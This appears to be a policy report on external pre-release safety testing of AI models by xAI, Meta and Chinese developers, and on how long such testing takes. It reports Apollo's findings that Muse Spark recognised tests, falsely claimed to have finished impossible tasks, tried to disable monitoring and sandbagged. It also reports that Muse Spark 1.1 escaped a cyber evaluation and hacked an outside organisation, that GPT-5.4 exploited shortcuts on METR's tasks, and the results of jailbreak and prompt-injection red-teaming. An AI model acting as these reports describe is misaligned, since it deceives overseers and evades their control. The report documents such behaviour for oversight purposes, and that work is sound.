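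The card includes no outside test of the model's biology capabilities. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three times the score of human experts, and xAI concluded that the model was below the danger thresholds in its framework. That may be right, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. xAI did not report any tests like SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.5.

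### Why most of the thanked partners are not safety testers

At the end of the Grok 4.6 card, xAI thanks 14 "evaluation partners" by name. Nearly all of them measured how useful the model is at work, so the number of partners is a poor basis for comparison with the outside testing OpenAI had for GPT-5.5. Atopile, which makes tools for electronics design, tested whether Grok could design circuits. Databricks tested whether it could answer questions about office documents, and Vals AI ran a set of legal tasks created by the legal software company Harvey. Others measured programming or the design of mechanical parts.

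xAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to show where Grok 4.6 is most useful, and these scores serve that purpose. A model could do well on every one of these tests and still help someone make a weapon, because none of the tasks involves a harmful request or checks for deception.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data for them, is the exception. It tested whether Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model responded correctly in 97.9% of cases. xAI's list of later changes doesn't include this result, so Scale AI probably produced it before release. If so, Grok 4.6 technically belongs in the top state of disclosure, "named testers with findings", because one refusal score in one narrow subject is enough to qualify.

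xAI arranged for more than a dozen outside organisations to test a model around the time of release, and it named those that measured commercial usefulness. It evidently has no general rule against naming outside organisations, so such a rule probably doesn't explain why the hacking evaluators are anonymous. They may have asked for anonymity themselves, particularly if they were a government body such as CAISI, but xAI has not said so.

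### LatchBio and Grok 4.7

xAI did name an outside safety evaluator in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (1 September 2026): LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 on a benchmark that Wintermute, Watson and colleagues had described in July in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (2026). The benchmark mixes 61 routine research tasks with 46 that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model in the test scored above 50% on both.

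LatchBio ran these tests after Grok 4.6 came out, so they were not pre-deployment testing. LatchBio also found that the version then in use did much better than versions it had tested earlier. xAI had evidently changed the model or its safeguards without changing the name. The safety results in the August card may therefore not describe the Grok 4.6 that customers were using in September. LatchBio did not disclose who paid for the work or on what terms. xAI promised broader testing before release and "more third-party evaluations" in future.

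Three weeks later xAI launched Grok 4.7. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported the company's claim that the model had set records for blocking malicious requests on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench. HackerBench is xAI's internal test, and Deutscher did not report who ran LatchBio's benchmark this time, or when. Grok 4.7 also has a new base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, so outside findings about Grok 4.6 may not apply to it.

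xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models, but it is unclear whether it has done so for Grok 4.7. The outside safety results that readers could examine by then, with a named tester and a published benchmark, were Scale AI's refusal score and LatchBio's tests of Grok 4.6. Readers could not examine the work that would reveal most about an unreleased Grok, such as the audit for scheming and the five weeks with a helpful-only model.

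## How did Meta go from silence on Llama 4 to naming its testers?

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025 and said nothing about outside safety testing. A year later it released Muse Spark, from its next model family, and kept the weights private. This time it published results from five outside organisations and named the firms that had tested the model or advised on the tests.

Meta's silence on Llama 4 was a step back from its earlier disclosures. In the 2023 paper that introduced Llama 2, Meta described attacks on the model by more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and unnamed outside vendors. In 2024 it studied whether Llama 3.1 helped people hack, but the 62 volunteers were its own staff.

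External testing could have revealed something useful about Llama 4. While preparing Muse Spark, Meta ran Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it scored 26.1%, slightly above human experts. This doesn't show that Llama 4 was dangerous, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and Meta could not recall them.

### Which firms tested Muse Spark and which gave advice

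Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which contains the outside testers' findings, is dated 28 April, so the public had the model for almost three weeks before it could read those findings.

The Future of Life Institute lists eight outside organisations for Muse Spark, but Meta reports test results from only four of them and describes the other four as consultants. The list leaves out a fifth tester, Gray Swan, which attacked the model before launch.

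| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tester | Looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model recognises tests |
| Irregular | Tester | Measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| HandshakeAI | Tester | Had people try to jailbreak the model and the finished product |
| Scale AI | Tester | Measured resistance to seriously harmful requests |
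| Gray Swan | Tester | Attacked the model with instructions hidden in material it reads |
| Faculty | Adviser | Helped Meta build tests of chemical and biological risk |
| SecureBio | Adviser | Advised on biosecurity; also created several benchmarks that Meta ran |
| Deloitte and Frontier Design | Advisers | Took part in the same biosecurity advisory work |

Irregular's results are the clearest case of an outside test supporting one of Meta's risk judgements. Irregular gave Muse Spark 27 tasks that each required a single hacking skill, and the model solved 19 of them at least once in 20 tries. It finished none of the ten scenarios that required a complete attack across several machines. Meta ran the same challenges with its own software and found no significant difference in the results. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate, partly because Muse Spark could not combine its separate skills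 into a full attack.

HandshakeAI's work shows how a developer can use outside findings before release. Its testers spent about 149 hours on the work. They made 58 attempts to get prohibited answers from the Thinking version of Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, and nine succeeded. After Meta changed the system, the testers returned to 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, adapting their prompts rather than repeating them. Only two attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the system improved against skilled people working by hand. The testers used no automated attacks, could not see the model's chain of thought, and prioritized violent and non-violent crime, sexual crime and self-harm.

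Gray Swan's results were much worse for Meta. A single attack succeeded against 6.7% of its targets, and at least one of 100 different attacks succeeded against 66.6%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.2% and 21.7%. Meta called the test a baseline for future products because Muse Spark could not yet act widely through other companies' software. That reasoning was fair in April but became weaker in July, when Meta released a successor built for such tasks.

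The biggest gap was in biology and chemistry. These were the only areas in which Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" before safeguards, yet Meta ran the capability tests itself. Meta and Faculty had written 44 tasks on obstacles that someone planning a chemical or biological attack would face. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack.

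A separate group of unnamed consultants reviewed the design of some tasks and a sample of the model's answers. They agreed that the model without safeguards could make an attack easier. Like the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss, this review checked the developer's work and did not test the model independently. SecureBio's role was also smaller than for GPT-5.5, which it tested directly.

Meta acknowledged the danger by rating the model "high risk" itself. An outside test would have been more useful for checking whether the safeguards reduced that risk enough than for identifying the risk. Meta reported that its assistant refused 98% of harmful requests on a SecureBio benchmark, but it produced that figure itself.

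### How much access the testers had

The Future of Life Institute reports that the highest level of access Meta gave its evaluators was a helpful-only model with a higher query limit than ordinary customers get. It does not say which firms received that model. Meta's helpful-only version still refused some of the most dangerous chemical and biological tasks because Meta could not remove every trace of safety training, so Meta's staff had to jailbreak the model to measure its knowledge.

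According to the Institute, the outside tests finished before Muse Spark was in broad use inside Meta. This is better than OpenAI's practice with GPT-5.5, where the outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun. However, Meta gave early checkpoints to a small share of its users before the general release. It first made a preliminary risk assessment and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards, but in describing this trial it doesn't say whether the outside testers had finished.

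### What Apollo Research found

Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. In its reasoning, the model often called a scenario an "alignment test", sometimes named Apollo, and explained that it was behaving well because this was a safety evaluation.

This makes Apollo's other results hard to interpret. Muse Spark misrepresented or concealed something in 8% of cases on average when given an ordinary goal and no strong pressure to achieve it. The rate reached 30% on impossible programming tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished. Under strong pressure to pursue a goal, it tried to switch off monitoring at what Meta calls "significant rates". Apollo warned that it could not tell how much of the model's good behaviour reflected its real tendencies and how much was a response to being tested.

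Apollo also tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In tests where the model had no assigned goal but read that its performance would affect whether it was deployed, it underperformed at a statistically significant rate of 32%. Meta found a weaker effect in its own tests. When Meta told the model that showing too much expertise would lead to a shutdown, its average scores on chemistry and biology questions fell by 3.6 percentage points.

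Meta then examined whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. It reported an effect in three of 20 alignment evaluations, but the 20 include some in which the model never appeared to suspect a test, and Meta's detailed comparison covers about half that number. In all three affected evaluations, the model behaved better when it was suspicious. In one, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time when it didn't. Meta points out that something else could explain the difference. For example, an obvious trick question might both arouse suspicion and be easier to handle.

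Meta released the model anyway, reasoning that the problem did not affect the tests behind its release decision. On Meta's chemical and biological tests, Muse Spark wrote that it suspected a test in at most 2.1% of answers. The argument is reasonable, but Meta acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. Without Apollo's testing, readers might have had only Meta's own tests to rely on, and the model wrote that it suspected a test much less often on Meta's unpublished tests than on public ones.

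### Scale AI's ties to Meta

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, according to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Alexandr Wang, who had co-founded and run Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer that month. The purchase came after Llama 4 and about ten months before Muse Spark.

Scale AI is therefore outside Meta but not financially independent of it. Meta's safety report lists the chief AI officer as one of the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings. So a company that Wang had led, and that Meta now partly owned, supplied evidence about a model that Wang helped to approve. In its section on the test, Meta says that Scale AI "independently evaluated" Muse Spark and doesn't mention the stake. The Institute's entry for Meta lists the financial independence of Meta's evaluators as "not specified".

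The result does not look biased in Meta's favour. Scale AI used private questions from FORTRESS, a benchmark on which a lower score means a safer model. Muse Spark scored 20.3, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.8 but worse than GPT-5.4 Pro at 14.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.0. Meta AI, the product that people use, scored 24.0, worse than the model alone. Meta found the same pattern in its own jailbreak tests and attributed it mainly to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to comply.

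One unflattering result can't show that the relationship never matters. Scale AI might still choose an easier test next time, or leave a bad result unpublished. Meta has no known comparable stake in the other four testers, so the concern doesn't apply to them in the same way, though Meta may have paid them. Muse Spark would still be in the top state of disclosure without Scale AI on the list.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and later models

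Meta kept publishing safety reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta placed this version in the same risk categories as the original.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes large improvements in coding and in operating tools and computers. The evaluation report is dated the same day, whereas the previous one came three weeks after launch. Meta (2026) again judged that the model reached "high risk" before safeguards and moderate or lower risk with them.

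The clearest sign that outsiders were still involved came on 5 August, when Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cyber evaluation and hacked a real organisation. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner. Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) put more of the responsibility on Meta in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's containment, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

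The incident shows that Meta used an outside partner for Muse Spark 1.1, but not that the partner tested the model before release. By October, Meta had moved on to another model family, Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as helping AI agents with complex tasks.

### What else changed at Meta

Several other things changed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

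| Change | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Link that Meta draws to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Closed | Left out tests of harmful retraining because users cannot get the weights |
| Organisation | Meta's earlier AI teams | Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang | None stated, though the new division's staff wrote the safety report |
| Safety framework | Earlier version | Revised *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Direct: Meta tested the model under the framework |
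| State law | No duty to report outside testing | California requires a summary of evaluators' involvement | Mentions legal requirements without naming a law |
| Virology test score | 26.1% (Maverick) | 49.7% | High scores in biology contributed to the "high risk" rating |

Meta ties the change most closely to its revised framework. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Meta had evaluated Muse Spark extensively under that framework. In a post about the framework, Meta promised safety reports that would show how it tested its models, where its evaluations fell short and how it closed the gaps. This promise explains why Meta published so much more than it had for Llama 4, but not why it brought in outside testers, since a company could fill such a report with its own tests.

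California's law may also have prompted Meta to mention its testers, since it took effect in January 2026, three months before Muse Spark. But a developer can comply by summarising the involvement of outside evaluators in a few sentences, and Meta published scores, methods and several embarrassing findings, so the law may not be the reason for that level of detail. Meta also hadn't promised outside evaluation under the EU's code of practice, which it refused to sign.

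*Life After Llama* describes Meta's move to closed weights as a pivot away from its earlier strategy. The move made some outside testing more useful to the company, because Meta could fix the weaknesses that HandshakeAI found and keep updating the product after launch. Users of an open model can keep an old copy or remove the safeguards, which makes jailbreak testing less valuable, but testing for dangerous capabilities before release becomes more important because the developer can't take the model back.

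The new division's role is harder to assess. Fortune reported that the division spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems from the ground up, which gave it a chance to also change how Meta tested models. Meta has not said whether Wang or anyone else asked for outside testers. Because these changes all came within a year, Meta's record alone can't show which of them led it to use outside testers and name them.

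## Who checks Chinese models before release?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, reviews chatbots before Chinese developers can offer them to the public in China. It can delay a launch until it accepts the model's answers. These developers therefore can't choose their first outside examiner, whereas Meta chose the firms that tested Muse Spark.

The published rules mostly cover the content a model produces and don't call for tests of whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not named anyone who ran such tests before release, and Z.ai has named only a state institute, for one model.

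### The registration process

The review is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which China issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that this phrase covers practically any chatbot or image generator that the public can use through a chat page or an API.

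Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. They described roughly these steps:

1. The company files its algorithm. This is largely a formality, and for many products the process ends here.
2. For a public-facing generative model, a second and much harder registration follows. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, along with the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
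3. The company creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can question the unreleased model. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced these tests to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which.
4. If the regulator is unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.

Scholars disagree about what to call this. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who see it as registration, because many companies only have to file their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned it into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The test accounts and repeat rounds fit Sheehan's description better. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how often it holds a model back. There were 190 successful filings by August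 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records another 48 services for January and February 2026.

The interviews are more than two years old, so the details may well have changed. The lawyers also contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents to Beijing. The Future of Life Institute lists the penalties as fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

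### What the safety assessment measures

The question sets and pass marks come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but companies follow it because regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

| Question set | Minimum size | Questions drawn for a check | Pass mark |
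|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out risky content | 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The first set must cover all 31 risks in the standard. Eight concern politics and public order, including separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information and calls to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial misconduct (such as copyright infringement), violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

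The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, because the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

A model can give risky answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% mark. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, and a political risk may account for as few as 50 questions in a set of 2,000. A model could therefore fail every question about that risk and still score well above 90% overall. The score alone would not reveal this gap, though a regulator with a test account might notice it.

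The company also writes its own questions, so it has the same conflict of interest as any developer that tests itself. The regulator's tests partly protect against this, but after an important update the standard requires only another in-house assessment. In a note to its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it was unclear how far the standard's stricter parts can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

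### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

None of the 31 risks explicitly covers weapons, cyberattack or loss of control (an AI system that people can no longer correct or shut down). A regulator could stretch some of the broader entries, such as endangering national security, to cover instructions for making a nerve agent. But that would test only whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

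The standard's rules on hacking protect the model from hackers. Companies must monitor for malicious inputs and data theft, and must inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. No rule requires companies to test how well the model can attack other systems.

The 2025 national standard builds on technical guidance that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. In that guidance, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the warning.

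In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly found that China had no national rule or standard in force, binding or recommended, that explicitly addressed the severe risks of frontier models or specified how to assess them.

The CAC may test for more than the standard covers. It has never published what its examiners ask. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be "front and center", but that doesn't rule out other tests. A government that did check a model's knowledge of weapons would have good reasons to keep those checks secret.

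### Weights that anyone can download

The review applies to services, which do not include published model weights. The standard defines a provider as anyone offering generative AI through a chat page, a programming interface or something similar. Article 2 of the Interim Measures also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company with no public service there could apparently publish weights without registering anything.

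The large Chinese developers run public services in China, so the regulator has probably put questions to some version of most of their models. But the standard doesn't require a company to wait for this before uploading the weights. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies might launch products overseas first while waiting for their filing results at home.

Some of what the assessment measures carries over to a downloaded copy. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before filtering, so a model that passes avoids most of the listed content on its own. The keyword filters, the monitoring staff and the suspension of users who keep entering prohibited material apply only to the company's own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. If that person then offers the model to the Chinese public, they become a service provider and have to register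 it, but this requirement doesn't restrain a user abroad or a criminal working alone.

Checks before release matter more for Chinese developers than for OpenAI because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have all published the weights of leading models. Publishing weights can't be undone, and the state review covers it less than any other part of their business.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has disclosed no outside safety testing for V4 or for R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025. It published some internal tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, with the version of its R1 paper that ran in *Nature*. DeepSeek judged the model's built-in safety moderate, about level with that of the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that a separate system to screen prompts and answers improved safety considerably.

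The company openly warned that a jailbroken R1 could give instructions for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning made such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that people could retrain the public model and undo its protections. An outside tester might have raised problems like these in January, before the weights were public. The journal's referees examined the paper, but like the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, they were checking a company's account of its own work.

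The Future of Life Institute found no mention of even internal tests of DeepSeek's V4 for biological weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research. So, at least on the evidence to June 2026, DeepSeek disclosed less about its testing as its models improved.

The Institute found no outside testing of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Qwen 3.5 Max either, and no internal testing of Qwen 3.5 Max for those three dangers. But it credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with having two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in the company's security team.

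DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the state's 2025 standard, as did several universities and a research centre of the Ministry of Public Security. The two companies' silence about outside testing therefore doesn't mean they ignore safety assessment. But the standard's assessment leaves out the risks that Western evaluators concentrate on.

### Z.ai

Z.ai is the only one of the four that has named an outside tester. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on GLM-4.6 with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

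Z.ai said it had shared a helpful-only model with no limit on the number of queries, and that evaluators could publish their findings after release without asking permission. By contrast, OpenAI caps its evaluators' queries and requires approval before they publish anything they learned before release.

It is less clear what CAICT tested for. Z.ai said the tests covered "general safety issues", which could mean little more than the content tests in the national standard. But when asked about timing, Z.ai said that all external evaluations of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test), scheming and cyber-offence had finished before GLM-4.6 was in broad use inside the company. If that is accurate, someone outside the company tested a Chinese model for severe risks before release. Neither Z.ai's answers nor the Institute's entry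 includes any findings, so nobody can check Z.ai's account.

In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no such testing for GLM-5. The two answers may be compatible, because the 2026 question asked about independent organisations testing for dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai may have decided that CAICT's work on general safety did not qualify. A CAC review wouldn't count either, since the company doesn't commission it.

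Z.ai itself has disclosed little about GLM-5's safety testing. It said the version it released was the one used in its final safety evaluations, but it did not describe those evaluations. It also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. Z.ai presented this score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion from it about risk.

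### Moonshot

Moonshot, which the AI Safety Index does not cover, disclosed more about one severe risk than the other three. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release the day after that deadline.

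While training the model, Moonshot noticed that it was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

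Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test. The model received the source code and compiled version of a program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint. To succeed, it had to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81.0%.

The comparison is useful because developers seldom publish results with and without a safety measure. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the resulting model can write working attacks for four out of five of these flaws. Maier notes that it is still much better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

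Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), and that closed models available for at least three months are more capable. It adds that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. These arguments are reasonable, but the comparison with closed models depends on an internal test that outsiders can't repeat. An independent evaluator could have checked the comparison and tried to train the missing skills back into the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see how easily a criminal could restore them.

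For twelve days, people could use K3.1 Pro while Moonshot still controlled the only copy of the weights, which left time for a short test. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already tested the model in that period. The firm measured ability, however, and no outside safety test from those twelve days appears to be public.

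Outsiders had used a similar gap in July. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights later, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, apparently before the weights did. The public could already use the model, so this was not pre-deployment testing, and it is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated. But a developer of open models that stages its release this way can let evaluators test the live product and still decide not to publish the weights.

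### Does state review replace voluntary testing?

A Chinese developer could fairly complain that Western scorecards don't count the outside scrutiny it faces. The CAC's examiners are outsiders who see the model before the Chinese public does and can delay its launch. By contrast, UK AISI could not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 with safeguards that AISI had been unable to check. The AI Safety Index entry on outside testing for DeepSeek and Alibaba is "No public mention", although both run public chatbots in China and have presumably been through the CAC's review.

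The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that Chinese and American companies are difficult to compare fairly, and suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they expect the government to set the rules. Such a company has less reason to hire a private evaluator, and might worry about how officials would react to an embarrassing report.

However, state review can replace voluntary testing only if it tests for the same things, and the published rules suggest that it doesn't. Asking a model a thousand questions about subversion, discrimination and copyright is a poor test of whether it can complete an attack on a corporate network. On the available evidence, Western scorecards underrate how much outside checking Chinese chatbots get in general, but they are probably right that nobody outside these companies routinely tests the models for severe risks before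 release. The main reason for doubt is that the government may run such tests in secret. The Institute's reviewers were harsher, and called it "complete passivity" to leave the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They pledged to run red-team exercises, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company can do this with its own staff, so the pledge is weaker than even the Seoul commitment to consider external evaluation.

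Chinese developers that wanted a domestic evaluator to examine an unreleased model would have at least one obvious candidate, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory has also tested models for these dangers, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but those models were already public.

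### Draft rules on severe risks

The Chinese government has signalled that it wants to cover these risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document without legal force, warns about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also asks developers to test regularly for signs that they could lose control of a model. The Future of Life Institute reads the framework as a sign that national standards on frontier risks will follow soon.

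A more specific draft standard from Shanghai lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but it would require detailed testing only for hacking, which includes malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, exploiting software flaws and manipulating people. The developer would have to set up an evaluation committee and write a report on its methods and errors, but it is unclear whether the committee would need any members from outside the company. A recommended national standard for evaluating the alignment of language models was also under review in mid-2026.

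The newest proposal is a set of draft export controls that China published in October 2026, a week before the launch of K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, ChinaTechNews reported. If officials decided that publishing model weights online counts as an export, developers such as Moonshot might have to show the government how well a model can hack before they release it.

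## How much time and staff does outside testing take?

Chinese developers must make time for the state's review of their chatbots. A voluntary outside test takes extra time and work, which gives any developer a reason to skip it. The known tests have been fairly short, though. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have usually given outside testers two to three weeks with a flagship model, and some of Anthropic's testers have had a week or less.

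| Model | Longest known access for an outside tester |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week |
| GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five |
| GPT-5.5 | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than two weeks, up to three |

The OpenAI and Google figures come from Future of Life Institute surveys, in which companies picked a range. They reported only the longest continuous access any tester had, so other testers may have had much less. xAI's claim of more than five weeks for Grok 4 would be the longest in the table, but xAI named no tester who could confirm it. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure for their 2026 models.

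Some earlier tests lasted longer. OpenAI says it gave more than 100 outside testers successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its release, according to material published with the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

### What testers can't finish in three weeks

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the five models in the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro could have met that standard.

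Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can try basic prompting and run public benchmarks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Evaluators with so little time tend to find only the obvious vulnerabilities. The paper draws here on reports by METR and UK AISI.

Checking the results takes time too. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts to get credit for some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator without time for this review would have reported about twice the corrected estimate.

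More staff can partly make up for a shorter test. UK AISI's experts needed only six hours for their universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staffing stays the same however long the test lasts, so their comparison doesn't show what a much larger team could do in a week.

### When a test delays a release

A test delays a release only if it takes longer than the other work that the developer has to do before launch anyway, such as running its own safety tests and preparing its servers. If the outside test and the other work start on the same day, then:

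*delay = max(0, testing time − time for other launch work)*

The delay is the larger of zero and the difference, so a test that finishes before the other work adds nothing.

xAI's plans for 2026 left little slack. On 28 June, Musk announced that the company would release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Suppose each release needs 15 days of other launch work. That number is an assumption for the sake of the example, not an xAI figure.

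| Length of outside test | Other launch work (assumed) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, about what Claude Sonnet 4.5's testers had | 15 days | None |
| 21 days, the upper limit for GPT-5.5 | 15 days | 6 days |
| 28 days, the EU code's 20 business days | 15 days | 13 days |

The effect of six days of outside testing on a monthly release schedule depends on how the company organises its work. If separate teams prepare successive models in parallel, each model comes out six days later, but the company still releases one a month. If the same people have to finish one launch before they start the next, a 30-day cycle becomes a 36-day cycle, and the company releases about ten models a year instead of twelve.

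xAI released models more slowly than Musk had planned. About five weeks passed between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and 40 days between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

Outsiders could have spent three weeks testing an early checkpoint of Grok 4.5 without delaying its release, because the underlying base model had finished training about six weeks earlier, in late May. Musk announced the model's private trial at SpaceX and Tesla ten or eleven days before the public release, so a 21-day test that started with that announcement would have delayed the release by another ten or eleven days.

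The drawback is that outside testers would have tested the base model rather than the finished Grok 4.5. xAI added data from the coding assistant Cursor in supplemental training to make the model much better at programming, and Musk said reinforcement learning was still improving it in late June. Programming skill helps with hacking, so a test of the base model could have understated what the finished model could do.

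Developers that use outside testers may also release a model that differs from the one tested. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests can make the mismatch worse because the developer may keep changing the model during testing. One solution is to run the slower tests on an early version, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. OpenAI made this possible for GPT-5.5 by giving testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates.

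The formula also leaves out the time a developer needs to fix serious problems that testers find, and the time testers need to check the fixes. OpenAI did not wait for testers to check its fix to GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A company worried about its launch date may therefore fear the delay after a bad result more than the test itself, though the flaw would be the cause of that delay.

### Staff and money

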